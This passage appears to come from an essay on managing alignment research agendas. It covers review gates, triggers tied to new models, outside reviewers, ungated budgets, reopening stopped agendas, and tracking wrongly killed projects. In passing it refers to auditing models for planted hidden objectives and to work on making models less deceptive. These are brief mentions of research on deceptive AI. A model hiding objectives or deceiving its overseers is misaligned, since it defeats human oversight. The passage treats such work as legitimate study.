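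The research director could shorten the deadline for any work that consists of proving a precise statement. She should commission new attempts to prove and to refute the statement whenever a clearly stronger model appears. She shouldn't shorten the time for finding the right statement or for understanding a proof, because there is less evidence that AI has sped up either. Special cases also deserve less credit than they used to, because a model can now produce dozens of them. The theorists should have to say what each new case teaches them about networks.

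Faster competition may also push theorists to publish whatever they have before a model overtakes them. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own because of rumours that an AI proof was coming. A gate that counted publications would add to the rush.

### Dates, new models and outside reviewers

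Both illustrations have fixed dates, but a new model can make a project pointless long before its next gate, as ARIA found. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had developed a method for making a model less deceptive, and that it outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. The method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. A team working on the same problem by hand should be able to discuss that result before its December gate.

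Companies release new models so often that a team preparing for a review after each one would do little else. A numerical trigger avoids most of this work. Somebody outside the team reruns the baseline with each major model and calls a review only if the result reaches a set number. For the auditing method, the trigger might be the baseline finding 45 of the 60 planted objectives. The new method would then have to find 56 to pass the strict threshold, so the test would have almost no room to show an improvement. The head of evaluations would have to choose between a harder test and ending the agenda because existing tools are good enough.

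ARIA planned to use both internal and external evaluators, and required any reviewer with a real or perceived conflict of interest to withdraw. A strict version of this rule might exclude nearly everyone who understands alignment research, because the field is small and its members compete for the same grants. The organisation can reduce the problem by asking outsiders narrower questions that don't require them to judge whether the agenda matters. For example, a statistician who has never worked on alignment can confirm that the auditor found five more objectives and not six, and a complexity theorist can say whether a conjecture is trivial.

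Someone has to judge whether an agenda meets its criteria, and insiders may not notice how narrow their approach is. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent the debate approach to alignment, worked at DeepMind before joining Britain's AI Security Institute. In *Reflections on AISI*, he writes that safety work inside AI companies tends to fall within a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink. A reviewer from a different kind of organisation might notice this, but one who favours a rival strategy may be too ready to stop the work.

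### Money without gates

An organisation that gates everything will fund only work that somebody can describe in advance. To protect variety, it could leave 10% of its research budget ungated and let a few people spend it as they like, asking them for at most a short note each year on what they tried. Irving plans to pursue several different bets at a new nonprofit because he doesn't think any single one is "all that likely to work". If six independent bets each had a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 47%.

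Critics could say that managers would use ungated money to keep stopped projects going, as those at the firm with the "death row" would probably have done. A simple rule would bar anyone from spending ungated money on an agenda for a year after it is killed. This will sometimes block a good idea for a year, and the 10% figure is arbitrary. An organisation with only three researchers probably can't spare a large enough share to be useful, and would do better to give each of them a few free weeks.

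### Bringing a stopped agenda back

Some agendas fail because they are tried too early, so when an organisation kills one, it should write down what would justify reopening it. For the auditing method, the condition might be that another group has published a better way of reading activations, or that the original code passes the original test on a new model. A condition as loose as Google DeepMind's for returning to SAE research would lead to arguments about whether it had been met.

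After an agenda is stopped, its researchers may keep working on the method in their evenings and ask for another test every few months. Each test gives a useless method another chance to pass by luck. With the lenient threshold, such a method passes 15% of the time, so it would pass at least one of four independent tests about 48% of the time. With the strict threshold, that falls to about 10%. A stopped agenda should therefore have to meet the strict threshold on models the team hasn't seen, in a test run by somebody who never worked on the agenda. These requirements are stricter than those for a new agenda, and a method that has improved only a little will remain stopped.

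### Keeping a record of false kills

Without records, an organisation will learn almost nothing about its false kills, the agendas it stopped that would have worked, although it will learn about its false passes when they fail after using more resources. At every gate, it should record the test result, the decision, the reasons, and each reviewer's estimate of the chance that the agenda would succeed. Three years later, somebody should check whether another group made the stopped idea work.

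That check will miss most of the mistakes. If no other organisation was working on the idea, killing the project means nobody will find out whether the idea was good. A better but less comfortable method is to continue a few stopped projects, chosen by lottery, at low cost. Suppose an organisation stops 20 projects over five years, continues 5 of them at random and finds that 1 succeeds. Its best estimate is that a fifth of the kills, or about four of the 20, were mistakes.

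The head of evaluations may reasonably object that she would be paying for work she has just judged not worth funding, and that researchers would treat the lottery as a second chance. She could limit the lottery to projects that narrowly missed their threshold, where her judgement is least reliable, but she would then learn nothing about the clear failures. Reviewers may also write their reasons more cautiously if they know someone will check them later.

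The sample would also be very small. One success in five is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 72%. Organisations could pool their records if they were willing to show one another their mistakes. Twelve organisations with five continued projects each would have 60 cases, and if 12 of those projects succeeded, the range would narrow to about 11% to 32%.
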